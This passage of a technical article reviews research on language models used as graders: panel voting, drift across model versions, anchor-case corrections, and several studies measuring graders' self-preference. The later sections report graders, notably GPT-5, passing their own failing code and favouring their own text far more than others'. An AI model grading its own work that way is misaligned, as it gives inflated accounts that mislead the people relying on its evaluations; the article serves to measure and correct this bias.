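| *Agreement Overstates Evidence* | 10 | 0.21 | 3.5 |

A panel is a sensible choice for a team that doesn't know which grader is best, but a team with anchor cases can find out and may then need only one grader. On Kohli's sentence pairs, the panel's majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 67.5% for the average grader and 71.8% for the best one. On two further sets of sentences, the best single grader beat the panel by 6.5 and 2.5 points. In *SynthAVE*, however, the panel beat all its members.

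Choosing graders from different companies helps somewhat. In *SynthAVE*, the error correlation was 0.53 within a model family and 0.34 between families. In Kohli's main test it was about 0.44 within and 0.39 between, and the most similar pair of all was Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, at 0.60. Brand names are therefore a poor guide, and it is better to calculate the correlations from the anchor cases. Kohli's estimates settled after about 200 cases. Asking the graders to reason step by step didn't make them more independent, and in fact raised the correlation to 0.46. (A panel may also dilute one member's self-preference, but that requires a separate test.)

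Correlated errors also distort the margin of error. If ten graders each judge the same 100 pairs of answers, the team has 1,000 votes but only 100 pairs. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* found that treating the votes as independent makes a result look more certain than it is. The team should first combine the ten votes on each pair, then calculate the margin of error from the 100 combined verdicts.

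### Clearer rubrics without human labels

When graders disagree, an unclear rubric may be the cause. Han and Kim tested whether a model could find and rewrite the unclear parts without human labels. Their graders were three Claude models, GPT-6 Luna and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite.

An editing model, Claude Opus 5.5, first split each rubric into separate criteria. The five graders applied the criteria to a fifth of the material. The editor then rewrote the criteria on which they disagreed most, using the disputed cases and the graders' stated reasons. As a control, it rewrote an equal number of other criteria in the same way. The researchers tested the rubrics on the remaining material and used human labels only to measure the results.

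Krippendorff's alpha, which works like kappa but allows more than two graders, measures agreement among the graders. A rank correlation measures their agreement with people on summaries and chat replies, and macro F1 measures it on medical answers. The table shows how much each measure changed when the rewritten rubric replaced the original, with 95% intervals.

| Benchmark | Change in agreement among graders | Change in agreement with people |
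|---|---|---|
| SummEval (news summaries) | +0.069 (0.046 to 0.092) | −0.007 (−0.037 to 0.021) |
| HealthBench (medical answers) | −0.012 (−0.031 to 0.007) | −0.023 (−0.043 to −0.003) |
| USR (chat replies) | +0.027 (0.007 to 0.047) | +0.005 (−0.011 to 0.023) |

The most informative result came from SummEval, where the graders agreed with one another clearly more than before, but no more with the human experts. The upper end of the interval for agreement with the experts is a gain of about 0.02. Rewriting the control criteria produced almost none of the extra consensus, so the graders' disagreement had correctly identified which criteria to rewrite. The other two benchmarks showed no reliable change in either kind of agreement after the researchers allowed for running nine tests. On HealthBench, the editor had changed only 5 of 34 criteria, which affected 15% of the cases.

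This probably happened because the editor had to choose between readings without knowing which one the experts intended. Suppose the refund team's rubric requires a reply to be "complete", and some graders take this to include the exception for faulty goods while others don't. Rewriting the rubric so that replies needn't mention the exception would make the graders agree, but on the wrong verdict if the experts think the exception matters. Han and Kim suggest using disagreement to find unclear criteria and a small set of human labels to decide what those criteria should mean.

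### Comparing consensus with human judgement

In *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge*, Mukherjee, Hamna and colleagues (2026) asked whether graders that agree with one another also agree with people. They had 15 general-purpose models grade answers in Indian languages. Fourteen graded answers to health questions, and five graded 1,182 answers about health, finance and everyday life in eight languages. Three people had rated each answer in the second set, so the researchers could measure agreement among graders, among people, and between graders and people. The figures are average correlations between two individual raters.

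| What the raters judged | Two graders | A grader and a person | Two people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether the answer did the task | 0.530 | 0.418 | 0.474 |
| Whether the language was acceptable | 0.356 | 0.207 | 0.357 |
| Whether it contained made-up claims | 0.349 | 0.239 | 0.364 |

For task quality, which raters can check against the stated requirements, a grader agreed with a person almost as well as another person did. For the other two qualities, the graders agreed with one another about as much as people did, but they agreed with people only 58% and 66% as much as people agreed with one another. The graders therefore shared a standard that differed from the human one. On the health questions, the average correlation was 0.18 between two graders and only 0.09 between a grader and the human ratings.

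These comparisons are easy to get wrong, because a grader's ratings correlate better with the average of several people's ratings than with one person's. On task quality, the five graders' correlation with one person's ratings was 12% below the 0.474 correlation between two people. Their correlation with the three-person average was 0.519, and comparing that figure with 0.474 would wrongly suggest that they had exceeded the human standard.

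Larger panels agreed more closely with the human ratings, but the gains shrank as the panels grew. The next table shows the paper's results converted to correlations with the average of two people's ratings.

| Quality | One grader | Average of five graders | A third person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task quality | 0.49 | 0.63 | 0.55 |
| Acceptable language | 0.25 | 0.38 | 0.43 |
| Made-up claims | 0.29 | 0.41 | 0.44 |

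Mukherjee and colleagues estimate that even an unlimited panel of such graders would stay below the third person on the last two qualities. This estimate comes from extending a curve beyond five graders, and the predicted shortfalls are only about 0.03 and 0.01, so it is far from certain. The data directly support the smaller claim that five graders did worse than one person on both qualities.

### How much anchor cases add

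Mukherjee and colleagues also tested whether human-scored anchor cases could help two graders they had fine-tuned on health answers. They fitted a linear conversion for each quality on a random set of anchor cases and measured the correlation with human scores on the rest.

| Anchor cases | Sarvam-M | Gemma 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.044 | no usable result |
| 10 | 0.063 | 0.066 |
| 20 | 0.086 | 0.086 |
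| 40 | 0.112 | 0.109 |
| 80 | 0.131 | 0.132 |
| 160 | 0.144 | 0.150 |
| Scores left unconverted | 0.136 | 0.154 |

With 80 anchor cases or fewer, the conversion did harm. These graders' scores were so weakly related to the human scores that a small sample could easily give the line the wrong slope or even reverse the ranking. Adding human-scored examples to the prompt raised Sarvam-M to 0.184, which is still very weak, and the researchers tried this on only one model.

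Sunkavalli's results look much more encouraging, but the two studies measured different things. Without any conversion, the graders' typical error was 191 points. Adding a constant estimated from 10 anchor essays cut it to 167, while using 30 essays cut it to 162 and 100 cut it to 160. A few anchor cases are enough to correct a grader that scores 100 points too low, but the correction doesn't change its correlation with the human scores.

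### When the provider changes the model

Sunkavalli's 12 graders included five pairs of older and newer models, which shows how far a scale can move at an upgrade:

| Change of grader | Change in average score (scale 0–1,000) |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 to 4.5 | +45 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6 | −133 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 to 4.6 | −19 |
| Amazon Nova Lite to Nova 2 Lite | +125 |
| Llama 3.3 70B to Llama 4 Maverick | −71 |

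If a school switched its grader from Sonnet 4.5 to Sonnet 4.6 between two terms, its pupils' scores would fall by 133 points, about three-quarters of a standard deviation, even if they wrote just as well. All the models ran on one hosting service, so some of the change may come from the software that runs them, but the school would get the same wrong result either way.

The simplest precaution is to keep using the same version of the grader model. Providers often offer a general model name that always points to the latest release, as well as names for particular versions. The team should use a version-specific name and record it with every score, along with the prompt and settings. Rewording the rubric also counts as a change. When Sunkavalli paraphrased his English rubric, the order of the graders from harshest to most lenient changed considerably, although a Portuguese paraphrase left it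 nearly the same.

Keeping the grader on a fixed model version only postpones the problem, because providers retire old models. Sunkavalli lost access to Sonnet 4 midway through his study. A team that must keep the same grader for years can use a model with downloadable weights and run it on its own computers.

### Re-scoring the anchor cases

To detect drift, the team regrades the same anchor cases regularly, say every week, and compares the new verdicts with the original ones. The comparison also helps the team interpret a fall in a candidate's pass rate. If the anchor verdicts have not changed, the candidate's replies have probably got worse or the customers' questions have got harder. If the anchor verdicts have changed too, the grader has changed.

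Suppose the refund team's grader originally passed 64 of the 100 anchor replies, and this week it passes 54. Eleven replies went from pass to fail and one went from fail to pass. If the changes were due to chance alone, each changed verdict would be equally likely to go either way. A split at least as uneven as 11 to 1, in either direction, would then happen about 0.6% of the time.

The team needs to set its alarm limit before it sees the results. A limit of 5% is too loose for weekly checks, since it would cause two or three false alarms a year. A limit of 1% would cause about one every two years, and the 11-to-1 split would still set off the alarm.

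For numerical scores, the team can use the average change. Say it has 50 anchor replies scored from 0 to 10, and the change in a reply's score between two runs of the unchanged grader has a standard deviation of 0.8 points. The standard error of the average change is 0.8 / √50, or 0.11 points. A common limit is three standard errors, so the team would investigate any average change of more than 0.34 points. It should average several runs to get the starting scores, because a single unusual starting run could cause an alarm every week.

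The number of cases to re-score depends on the smallest change that matters. In Sunkavalli's tests, re-scoring 20 essays had at least an 86% chance of detecting each of the four larger changes, with false alarms about 5% of the time. Detecting the 19-point change took about 100 essays. Checking for a change in agreement with the human scores was less sensitive. With 20 essays, it had a 77% chance of detecting even the 133-point change, and it could not show whether the grader had become harsher or more lenient.

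After an alarm, every grade since the last normal check is in doubt. Weekly checks limit the regrading to one week's work.

### Linking the old scale to the new one

The reference labels show what kind of change has occurred. In the refund example, the experts had passed 60 of the anchor replies and failed 40:

| | Old version | New version |
|---|---|---|
| Good replies passed | 54 of 60 (90%) | 48 of 60 (80%) |
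| Bad replies passed | 10 of 40 (25%) | 6 of 40 (15%) |

The new version is stricter with both good and bad replies. For a candidate whose replies are good 40% of the time, the expected pass rate falls from 51% to 0.40 × 0.80 + 0.60 × 0.15 = 41%. If the team corrected the new pass rate with the old error rates, it would get (0.41 − 0.25) / 0.65, or about 25%, and conclude that the candidate had become much worse. With the new error rates, it would get (0.41 − 0.15) / 0.65 = 40%, the same as before.

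Numerical scores need a conversion from the new scale to the old. The usual method in testing matches the averages and the spreads of the two sets of scores on the same cases:

linked score = old mean + (old standard deviation / new standard deviation) × (new score − new mean)

Suppose the old grader's scores on the anchor cases had a mean of 6.8 and a standard deviation of 2.0, while the new grader's have a mean of 5.6 and a standard deviation of 1.6. The ratio of the standard deviations is 1.25, so an 8 from the new grader becomes 6.8 + 1.25 × (8 − 5.6) = 9.8 on the old scale, and a 4 becomes 4.8. A team that used to pass replies scoring 7 or more should now pass those scoring about 5.8 or more.

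This link needs no human labels, but it preserves the old grader's faults. If the old grader was a point too harsh, the linked scores will be too. Small errors also accumulate when a team links each version to the one before. Comparing every new version directly with the experts' labels is safer. When Sunkavalli did this with 100 essays for each version, the false 133-point fall disappeared on average, and in 95% of trials the remaining error was within 13 points.

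The team can link the scales only if it has both graders' scores for the same cases, so it should save the old grader's scores on the whole anchor set while that model is still available.

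## Testing whether a grader favours its own output

Correcting a pass rate with shared anchor cases fails if the grader's error rates differ between candidates. The refund team has most reason to suspect this when the grader marks its own replies. Suppose it passes 60% of its own replies and 51% of another candidate's. The grader may favour itself, but its replies may also be better or have faults that are harder to spot. Researchers have devised several tests to separate these explanations, but the simpler ones can be badly misleading.

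### The gap between a grader's own scores and the others'

The crudest test compares the scores a grader gives itself with those it gives other models. This can't separate favouritism from quality, because the grader's own answers may be better. In *Beyond the Surface*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025) had Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct compare its own answers with those of Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. It chose its own 52.3% of the time, which on its own would suggest slight self-preference. But a majority of three unrelated models preferred Qwen's answers 54.5% of the time, so by that standard Qwen slightly underrated its own answers.

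The raw gap can also hide self-preference. If a weak model gives its own poor answers extra credit, they may score about the same as other models' answers, leaving little gap to notice.

### Subtracting the reference verdict

Chen and colleagues therefore subtract the reference verdict from the grader's own:

DBG score = share of comparisons in which the grader prefers its own answer − share in which the reference does

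"DBG" stands for the difference between the biased judge and the "gold" judge, a reference that came from GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 1.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V3. Qwen's DBG score is 52.3 − 54.5, or −2.2 points. The graders saw each pair in both orders to cancel out position bias. On 100 questions that people also judged, the reference gave one model a win rate of 66% and the people gave it 63%. The reference and the people agreed on only 74 of those questions, so the reference is better for measuring averages than for settling single cases.

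The DBG score adjusts for the quality of the answers but not for a grader's poor judgement. A grader that can't tell good answers from bad ones and chooses at random will pick its own answer half the time. If its answers deserve to win only 10% of comparisons, its DBG score is +40 points, and if they deserve to win 90%, its score is −40, even though who wrote the answers has no effect on its choices.

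This probably explains one of the study's main findings. When Qwen2.5 models of different sizes compared their own answers with those of Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, the smallest had a DBG score of 41.7 points and the 14-billion-parameter version only 2.1. Chen and colleagues concluded that larger models favour themselves less. But a grader that picked winners at random would also score about 42 if its own answers were actually better in 8% of comparisons, which is plausible for such a small model against one 140 times its size.

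### A regression on other people's scores

A regression can take account of how well a grader tracks quality. Spiliopoulou, Fogliato and colleagues (2025), in *Play Favorites*, fitted an equation that, for a single grader and a single quality, amounts to

grader's score = a + b × reference score + c × (1 if the answer is its own) + f × (1 if it is a related model's)

Here *a* is general leniency, *b* is how closely the grader follows the reference scores, *c* is self-preference and *f* is favour towards the grader's family. In the paper's illustration, *a* is 0, *b* is 0.8 and *c* is 0.25. If two answers both have a reference score of 0.5, the grader gives another model's answer 0.40 and its own 0.65. A grader that scored at random would have a *b* and a *c* of zero, so it would not appear self-preferring in this test.

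In one study, nine models each completed 596 question-answering and summarising tasks, producing 5,364 answers. Three trained people rated each answer on six qualities, such as completeness and correctness, and the nine models graded the same answers. The GPT models and Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored their own answers higher than the human ratings warranted. Two older Claude models showed almost no self-preference, and Llama 3 8B graded its own answers more harshly than those of other models. Claude and GPT graders also favoured answers from other models in their own family, while Llama and Mistral graders did not.

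The effects were small, but so were the differences between the candidates. Most average scores fell between 0.90 and 1. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet differed by about 0.02, roughly the size of the self-preference, so a bias of that size could reverse their order. The results barely changed when the researchers controlled for answer length or replaced the human ratings with scores from models of another family.

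Noise in the reference scores is a bigger problem for this method. Suppose a grader's scores match true quality exactly, with no self-preference, and its own answers are one point better on average. If half the variation in the reference scores within each group of answers is noise, the regression estimates *b* as 0.5 instead of 1. It therefore attributes only half a point of the advantage to quality and the other half to self-preference.

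The human ratings were noisy. Krippendorff's alpha among the three raters averaged only 0.28, although alpha tends to be low when nearly every answer gets a high rating, and all three raters agreed 81% of the time. Spiliopoulou and colleagues acknowledge that such noise can inflate their estimates. The inflation would be largest for the strongest models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so noise can't easily explain the result for GPT-3.5 Turbo, a weaker model.

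### Comparing a grader's failures with other models' failures

The refund team cares most about faulty replies that the grader passes, and a single average for good and bad answers together doesn't isolate those. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, split a grader's bias into two parts. The grader compares its own answer with a rival's and gives its own a share of the vote between 0 and 1. Accuracy is the share of questions on which its own answer really is better. The unearned share is its average vote for its own answer when that answer is worse, and the earned share is its average vote when that answer is better. Then

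bias = (1 − accuracy) × unearned share − accuracy × (1 − earned share)

The first product is credit that the grader gives itself without deserving it, and the second is credit that it deserves but withholds. With an accuracy of 0.6, an unearned share of 0.45 and an earned share of 0.85,

bias = 0.4 × 0.45 − 0.6 × 0.15 = 0.18 − 0.09 = 0.09

This is the same quantity as the DBG score. The grader gives itself 69% of the vote but deserves 60%. For a grader that picks at random, both shares are 0.5 and the formula reduces to 0.5 − accuracy, so bad judgement alone can produce a large bias.

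To remove that effect, the researchers keep the question and the rival's answer and replace the grader's inferior answer with another model's answer that also lost to the rival. The grader can't favour itself here, because neither answer is its own. If it still gives the inferior answer 0.41 of the vote, only 0.45 − 0.41 = 0.04 is specific to its own answers. (That 0.04 applies only to questions on which the grader's answer is worse. Averaged over all questions, it is 0.4 × 0.04, or 0.016.)

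Roytburg and colleagues used this control to repeat the experiments from four earlier studies, including the one by Chen and colleagues. For the Qwen2.5 models, the control reversed the effect of model size. The table shows the average vote for an inferior answer to AlpacaEval questions, with Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct as the rival throughout.

| Grader | Vote for its own inferior answers | Vote for other models' inferior answers | Gap in points |
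|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 49.8% | 50.0% | −0.2 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 48.7% | 49.1% | −0.4 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 41.4% | 43.7% | −2.3 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 35.8% | 32.5% | 3.3 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 24.9% | 15.7% | 9.2 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 22.3% | 10.4% | 11.9 |

The smallest model's judgements were close to random. The larger models made fewer mistakes overall, but more of those mistakes were specific to their own answers.

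### What the 89.6% figure means

Roytburg and colleagues report that evaluator uncertainty accounts for an average of 89.6% of measured self-preference across the experiments. The remaining self-preference was no longer statistically significant in about half of the experiments, and it was zero or negative in roughly four in ten.

The percentage reduction depends on what the researchers initially counted as self-preference. They started from the unearned share, which includes every vote a grader casts for its own inferior answer, whatever the cause. In the worked example, this share falls from 0.45 to 0.04, a reduction of 91%. A grader that tossed a coin would show a reduction of 100%, although few people would call its behaviour self-preference.

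The reduction also varies widely around the average, and it exceeds 100% when the remaining gap is negative. Llama 3.2 3B was 12.6 points harder on its own wrong answers to MMLU, a set of exam questions, than on other models', which counts as a reduction of 167%. On the same questions, Llama 3.3 70B gave its own wrong answers 65.4% of the vote and other models' wrong answers 42.1%. The remaining gap of 23 points is a reduction of only 64%. A team that uses a strong grader should not assume that nine-tenths of any apparent self-preference will disappear.

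The main weakness of the control is that an answer can lose narrowly or badly. GPT-4 gave its own inferior news summaries 18 to 23 points less of the vote than it gave other models' inferior summaries. But the other models included Llama 3.1 405B and DeepSeek-V3, both newer than GPT-4. Their summaries may have lost to the rival and still been better than GPT-4's. (The 89.6% matches the average in the paper's main table without the news summaries. With them, it would be about 94%.)

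Roytburg and colleagues tried two stricter ways of choosing the comparison answers on mathematics, coding and exam questions. One required the comparison model to have given the same wrong answer as the grader, and the second required it to have similar overall accuracy. Both gave broadly similar results, but with wider margins of error. The estimates for a few graders changed sign, so the larger gaps are better established than the small ones.

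### Grading against criteria that a program can check

Pombal and colleagues avoided disputed reference labels by using criteria that a program can verify. Twelve models from five families graded their own output and one another's on two benchmarks. The first, IFEval, has 541 prompts with instructions such as "no commas". The second, LiveCodeBench, asks for computer programs. The researchers used 177 of its problems, with 5,685 tests in total, and for each test a grader had to answer yes or no to whether the code would pass, without running it.

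They measured self-preference as a ratio:

ratio = false-pass rate on the grader's own output / average false-pass rate on output from models outside its family

A ratio of 1 means no self-preference, however lenient the grader is in general. The table gives the results for LiveCodeBench.

| Grader | False-pass rate, own code | False-pass rate, unrelated models' code | Gap in points | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
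| Gemma 3 4B | 13.9% | 9.0% | 4.9 | 1.5 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 59.7% | 61.5% | −1.8 | 1.0 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 52.3% | 50.9% | 1.4 | 1.0 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 79.2% | 67.8% | 11.4 | 1.2 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 77.8% | 57.9% | 19.9 | 1.3 |
| Qwen 3 4B | 28.8% | 13.0% | 15.8 | 2.2 |
| Qwen 3 30B | 30.4% | 28.1% | 2.3 | 1.1 |
| Qwen 3 235B | 6.3% | 7.6% | −1.3 | 0.8 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 19.9% | 3.3% | 16.6 | 6.0 |
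| GPT-5 | 38.0% | 1.9% | 36.1 | 20.2 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 38.0% | 22.3% | 15.7 | 1.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 29.7% | 16.6% | 13.0 | 1.8 |

Eight of the 12 graders had a ratio clearly above 1. The favour also extended to related models. GPT-5 passed failing code from gpt-oss-120b, another OpenAI model, about 12 times as often as failing code from unrelated models.

GPT-5's ratio of 20 is so large partly because GPT-5 almost never passed other models' failing code. If it had passed 10% of that code instead of 1.9%, the ratio would have been about 4, although the gap would still have been 28 points. GPT-5's own code failed only 337 tests, and GPT-5 wrongly passed 128 of those failures, which would raise its overall score by at most 2.3 points. Llama 4 Maverick's ratio is only 1.3, but its own code failed 2,095 tests, and its 20-point gap is wider than gpt-oss-120b's.

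A strong programmer's mistakes may also be subtler, so a grader could miss more of them without any favouritism. Pombal and colleagues tested this by comparing GPT-5 with one other model at a time, using only tests that both models' code had failed. GPT-5 passed its own failing code 5.5 times as often as Claude Sonnet 4.5's (95% interval 3.1 to 12.8), 7.1 times as often as gpt-oss-120b's and 12.3 times as often as Qwen 3 235B's. Test difficulty therefore explains part of the 20-fold ratio, but far from all of it. The evidence for gpt-oss-120b is less consistent. When the researchers grouped programs by how hard they were to grade, its ratio was 1.1 in one group and 8.4 in an even harder one.

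Even this comparison can't show that GPT-5 is partial to its own code, because two programs may fail the same test for different reasons. If GPT-5 misread the problem when it wrote the code, it may misread it in the same way when grading, and pass a fault it would notice in someone else's work. Whether graders recognise their own work or merely find it familiar is a separate question. Whatever the cause, the team would release faulty output.

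Self-preference was weaker on IFEval. Eleven of the 12 ratios were above 1, but only those for Qwen 3 235B (1.30) and Gemma 3 27B (1.08) were clearly so. GPT-5's ratio was higher, at 1.47, but rests on only 7 mistakes in 32 cases. Some graders also had little room to favour themselves. Gemma 3 4B wrongly passed 96% of other models' failures, so its ratio could not have gone above 1.04. When the open models compared two answers directly instead of checking each item, self-preference was clearly stronger.

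Longer reasoning did not solve the problem. With more reasoning on IFEval, Claude Sonnet 4.5's accuracy rose from 84% to 92%, but its ratio also rose, from about 1.0 to 1.6, perhaps because it improved more at catching other models' failures than its own. Roytburg and colleagues also found mixed effects from asking graders to reason step by step. For Qwen2.5 7B, the gap doubled from 9 to 19 points on mathematics problems but disappeared on MMLU.

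### How far scores move on medical answers

Programs can't check most of the criteria in HealthBench, the medical benchmark, so Pombal and colleagues used the majority verdict of five models, each from a different family, as the reference. They calculated how far each grader's score for each candidate differed from the reference score, then subtracted the grader's average difference to remove its general leniency.

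On a 100-point scale, Gemma 3 4B gave itself 10.9 points too many and GPT-5 gave itself 4.6 too many, enough to change the order of closely ranked models. But not every grader favoured itself. Llama 4 Maverick gave itself about the right score, and five of the 12 graders, including both Llama models and both Claude models, had a false-pass ratio below 1.

Some of the apparent self-preference in these shifts is a tendency that unrelated graders share. Two Llama graders and two of the three Qwen graders also gave Gemma 3 4B between 3 and 5 points too many, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave GPT-5 1.9 points too many. So perhaps 6 or 7 of Gemma's 10.9 points and 3 of GPT-5's 4.6 are specific to the grader.

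The reference can also be wrong. GPT-5 may sometimes have been right when the majority was not, which would inflate its measured self-preference. The reference also included votes from gpt-oss-120b, a model from the same family, which could hide some of GPT-5's self-preference. When the researchers left the grader's whole family out of the reference, GPT-5's ratio rose from 1.54 to 1.67 and gpt-oss-120b's from 1.00 to 1.26.

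Self-preference was also stronger on criteria about emergency referrals than on criteria with no theme label. On the emergency referral criteria, graders had roughly twice the odds of making a mistake in an answer's favour when the answer was their own. The estimate for criteria about communication was even higher, but its margin of error was too wide for it to be informative. Criteria that describe a fault, such as "is overly verbose", increased self-preference only slightly.

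### Whether a panel removes self-preference

A panel dilutes self-preference because each member has only one vote. Suppose the refund team's grader passes 40% of its own faulty replies and 25% of other candidates'. The team adds four unrelated graders that each pass 25% of all faulty replies, and a reply passes if at least three of the five pass it. The original grader's vote matters only when the other four split evenly, which happens 21% of the time if their errors are independent. The panel passes 13.5% of the grader's own faulty replies and 10.4% of the others', so the gap shrinks from 15 points to 3.

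Pombal and colleagues found the same pattern with a panel of five graders, one from each family. The table compares each member's ratio on LiveCodeBench with the panel's ratio for that member's code.

| Panel member | Ratio when it grades alone | Ratio when the panel grades |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 1.03 | 0.41 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 1.34 | 0.48 |
| Qwen 3 235B | 0.83 | 0.95 |
| GPT-5 | 20.15 | 4.18 |
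| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1.78 | 1.29 |

The panel was still about four times as likely to pass failing code from GPT-5 as failing code from unrelated models. GPT-5's own vote in close cases may explain some of this, but the other four graders may also have missed GPT-5's mistakes more often because those mistakes were harder to see. Even on tests that every model's code had failed, the five graders agreed more than chance would predict, so they were making some of the same mistakes. On IFEval, the panel lowered most ratios slightly, but none of the changes was statistically clear.

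### Testing without human labels

A team with no expert labels and no program to check the answers can look for pairs of equally good answers. If a grader chooses its own answer from such pairs more often than expected, quality can't be the reason. Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, built a test on this idea in four steps:

1. Twenty models each answered 100 questions.
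2. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored every answer from 0 to 10 on five qualities. Two answers to the same question counted as equal if their average scores differed by no more than 0.25 points.
3. Each grader had to prove that it wasn't guessing, by choosing the better answer in at least 80% of 100 pairs with a difference of 2.5 points or more.
4. Self-preference was the rate at which a grader chose its own answer from equal pairs, minus a baseline from comparisons that left its own answers out.

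The third step removes graders that choose at random, which distort the DBG score. The scoring cost about $78, compared with an estimated $5,000 to $7,500 for human labels. Yang and colleagues found that more capable models were not fairer, and that several of the best recognised quality well but still strongly favoured their own answers. Having graders compare answers one attribute at a time reduced the bias by 31.5% on average.

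The method depends on the equal pairs really being equal. Three experts sorted 1,000 answers into groups of similar quality, which agreed with the automatic method on 79.8% of pairs. That is respectable given that the researchers deliberately chose hard cases, but it leaves one pair in five in dispute. GPT-5 and Gemini also scored the same answer within 0.25 points of each other only 48% of the time, so their scores usually differ by more than the limit for calling two answers equal.

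This noise can make a strong model look biased. Suppose answers from a strong model and a weak model both score 8. The strong model usually writes better answers, so its 8 is more likely to be too low and the weak model's 8 too high. A perceptive grader that chooses the strong model's answer may therefore be right, but if that grader is the strong model itself, the test counts a correct choice as self-preference. A baseline that leaves out the grader's own answers can't correct for this. The finding that stronger models show more self-preference therefore needs support from studies with more reliable reference labels, and the results for Qwen2.5 and GPT-5 provide some.

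### Why the studies disagree

Roytburg and colleagues attribute about 90% of self-preference to general uncertainty, while Pombal and colleagues report a grader that was 20 times as likely to pass its own failures as other models' failures. Most of the apparent conflict comes from how the two results are expressed. Both studies start from how often a grader favours its own failures and how often it favours other models' failures. Roytburg and colleagues divide the second rate by the first to find the share that general error explains. Pombal and colleagues use the inverse, dividing the first rate by the second.

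| Grader and task | Own failures favoured | Others' failures favoured | Gap in points | Ratio | Share explained by general error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 0.5B, AlpacaEval | 49.8% | 50.0% | −0.2 | 1.0 | 100% |
| Worked example | 45% | 41% | 4 | 1.1 | 91% |
| Llama 3.3 70B, MMLU | 65.4% | 42.1% | 23 | 1.6 | 64% |
| Refund team's grader | 40% | 25% | 15 | 1.6 | 63% |
| GPT-5, LiveCodeBench | 38.0% | 1.9% | 36 | 20 | 5% |

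On IFEval, the median ratio among the 12 graders was about 1.07, which means general error explains about 93% of the rate. This is close to the other study's 89.6% average, so the two studies agree about many ordinary cases. They differ mainly in which cases stand out, because an average over many small and medium-sized models hides a few strong graders with a large preference for their own output.

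The choice of graders matters for the same reason. Roytburg and colleagues mostly tested models from 2024, many of them too small to grade the material well. GPT-5 makes few mistakes when grading other models' code, so general grading error can explain very little of its leniency towards its own code.

The studies also used different kinds of verdict. Pombal and colleagues found more self-preference when graders compared their own answer directly with a rival's than when they graded items one at a time. Finally, the reference labels differ in quality. Labels from programmatic tests are close to certain, while average ratings from people or models contain noise that can appear as self-preference in the regression and equal-pairs results.

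The better-controlled studies suggest that some graders favour their own inferior output over comparable output from other models. The size of the effect varies so much between graders and tasks that a published figure can't replace a test on the team's own material.

### What self-preference does to a corrected score

Self-preference distorts a corrected score in the same way as a polished style that hides mistakes. Suppose the refund team's grader passes the usual 90% of its own good replies, but 40% of its own faulty ones instead of the usual 25%. If 40% of its replies are good, its raw pass rate is 60%. Correcting with the general error rates lowers that only to 54%, so the grader would still rank above a candidate whose replies are good 50% of the time.

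With the error rates for the grader's own replies, the result is right:

(0.60 − 0.40) / (0.90 − 0.40) = 0.20 / 0.50 = 40%

For the correction, the team needs the grader's actual false-pass rate on its own replies, regardless of whether the extra mistakes come from favouritism or from faults that are hard to see.

### How many cases the refund team needs

The team's 40 faulty anchor replies are far too few to show whether the grader favours its own output. If 20 came from the grader and 20 from other candidates, and the grader passed 8 of its own and 5 of the others', the gap would be 15 percentage points, but its 95% interval would run from about −14 to +44. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true gap of that size, the team needs about 150 faulty replies from the grader and 150 from the other candidates. Both groups should fail the same rubric items, so that one doesn't contain mostly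 obvious faults and the other mostly subtle ones.

To find out why the rates differ, the team could have an unrelated grader score the same 300 replies. Suppose that grader passes 30% of the other candidates' faulty replies and 38% of the first grader's. Harder-to-spot faults would then explain about 8 of the original 15 points, leaving about 7 specific to the first grader. This assumes that subtle faults raise both graders' pass rates by the same number of points. With 150 replies in each group, the margin of error on those 7 points could be as large as 15 points, so the team would know that the rates differ but not how much of the difference is self-preference.

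If 60% of the grader's own replies are faulty, the experts must label about 250 random ones to find 150 faulty ones. Those labels alone would also give the grader's true pass rate to within about 6 points, without any correction. The team should use that pass rate for the current comparison and keep the separate error rates for later batches, when it wants to grade new replies without labelling another 250.

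## What triggers self-preference

Researchers have tested four possible triggers of self-preference. A grader may recognise its own text, favour text it finds predictable, respond to a label naming the author, or judge something more leniently because it produced it earlier in the same conversation. A team whose grader passes too many of its own faulty replies needs to know which trigger is responsible, because hiding the candidates' names helps only if the grader reacts to names, and rewording the replies helps only if it reacts to style.

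### Recognising its own text

The idea that graders favour their own text because they recognise it comes from *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (Panickssery, Bowman and Feng, 2024). "Recognise" here means only that a model can pick out its own text more often than chance, not that it has any sense of itself.

GPT-4, GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama 2 7B each summarised 1,000 news articles from XSUM and 1,000 from CNN/DailyMail, two collections that include a human-written summary of each article. Each model then received its own summary and another one, both unlabelled, and had to pick the one it had written. In a separate test, it had to pick the better one. GPT-4 identified its own summaries with 73.5% accuracy, while Llama 2 could not tell its summaries from those of the two GPT models.

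The researchers then fine-tuned GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 on 500 articles to identify their own summaries. The models' accuracy rose above 90%, and their preference for their own summaries also rose. Across all the fine-tuned versions, this preference increased roughly linearly with accuracy.

Graders chose the trained models' summaries over the original models' slightly less than half the time, which suggests that training had not improved the summaries in a way that might have justified the extra preference. The researchers also trained versions on unrelated tasks, such as choosing the longer summary or the one with more vowels, and their results followed the same linear trend.

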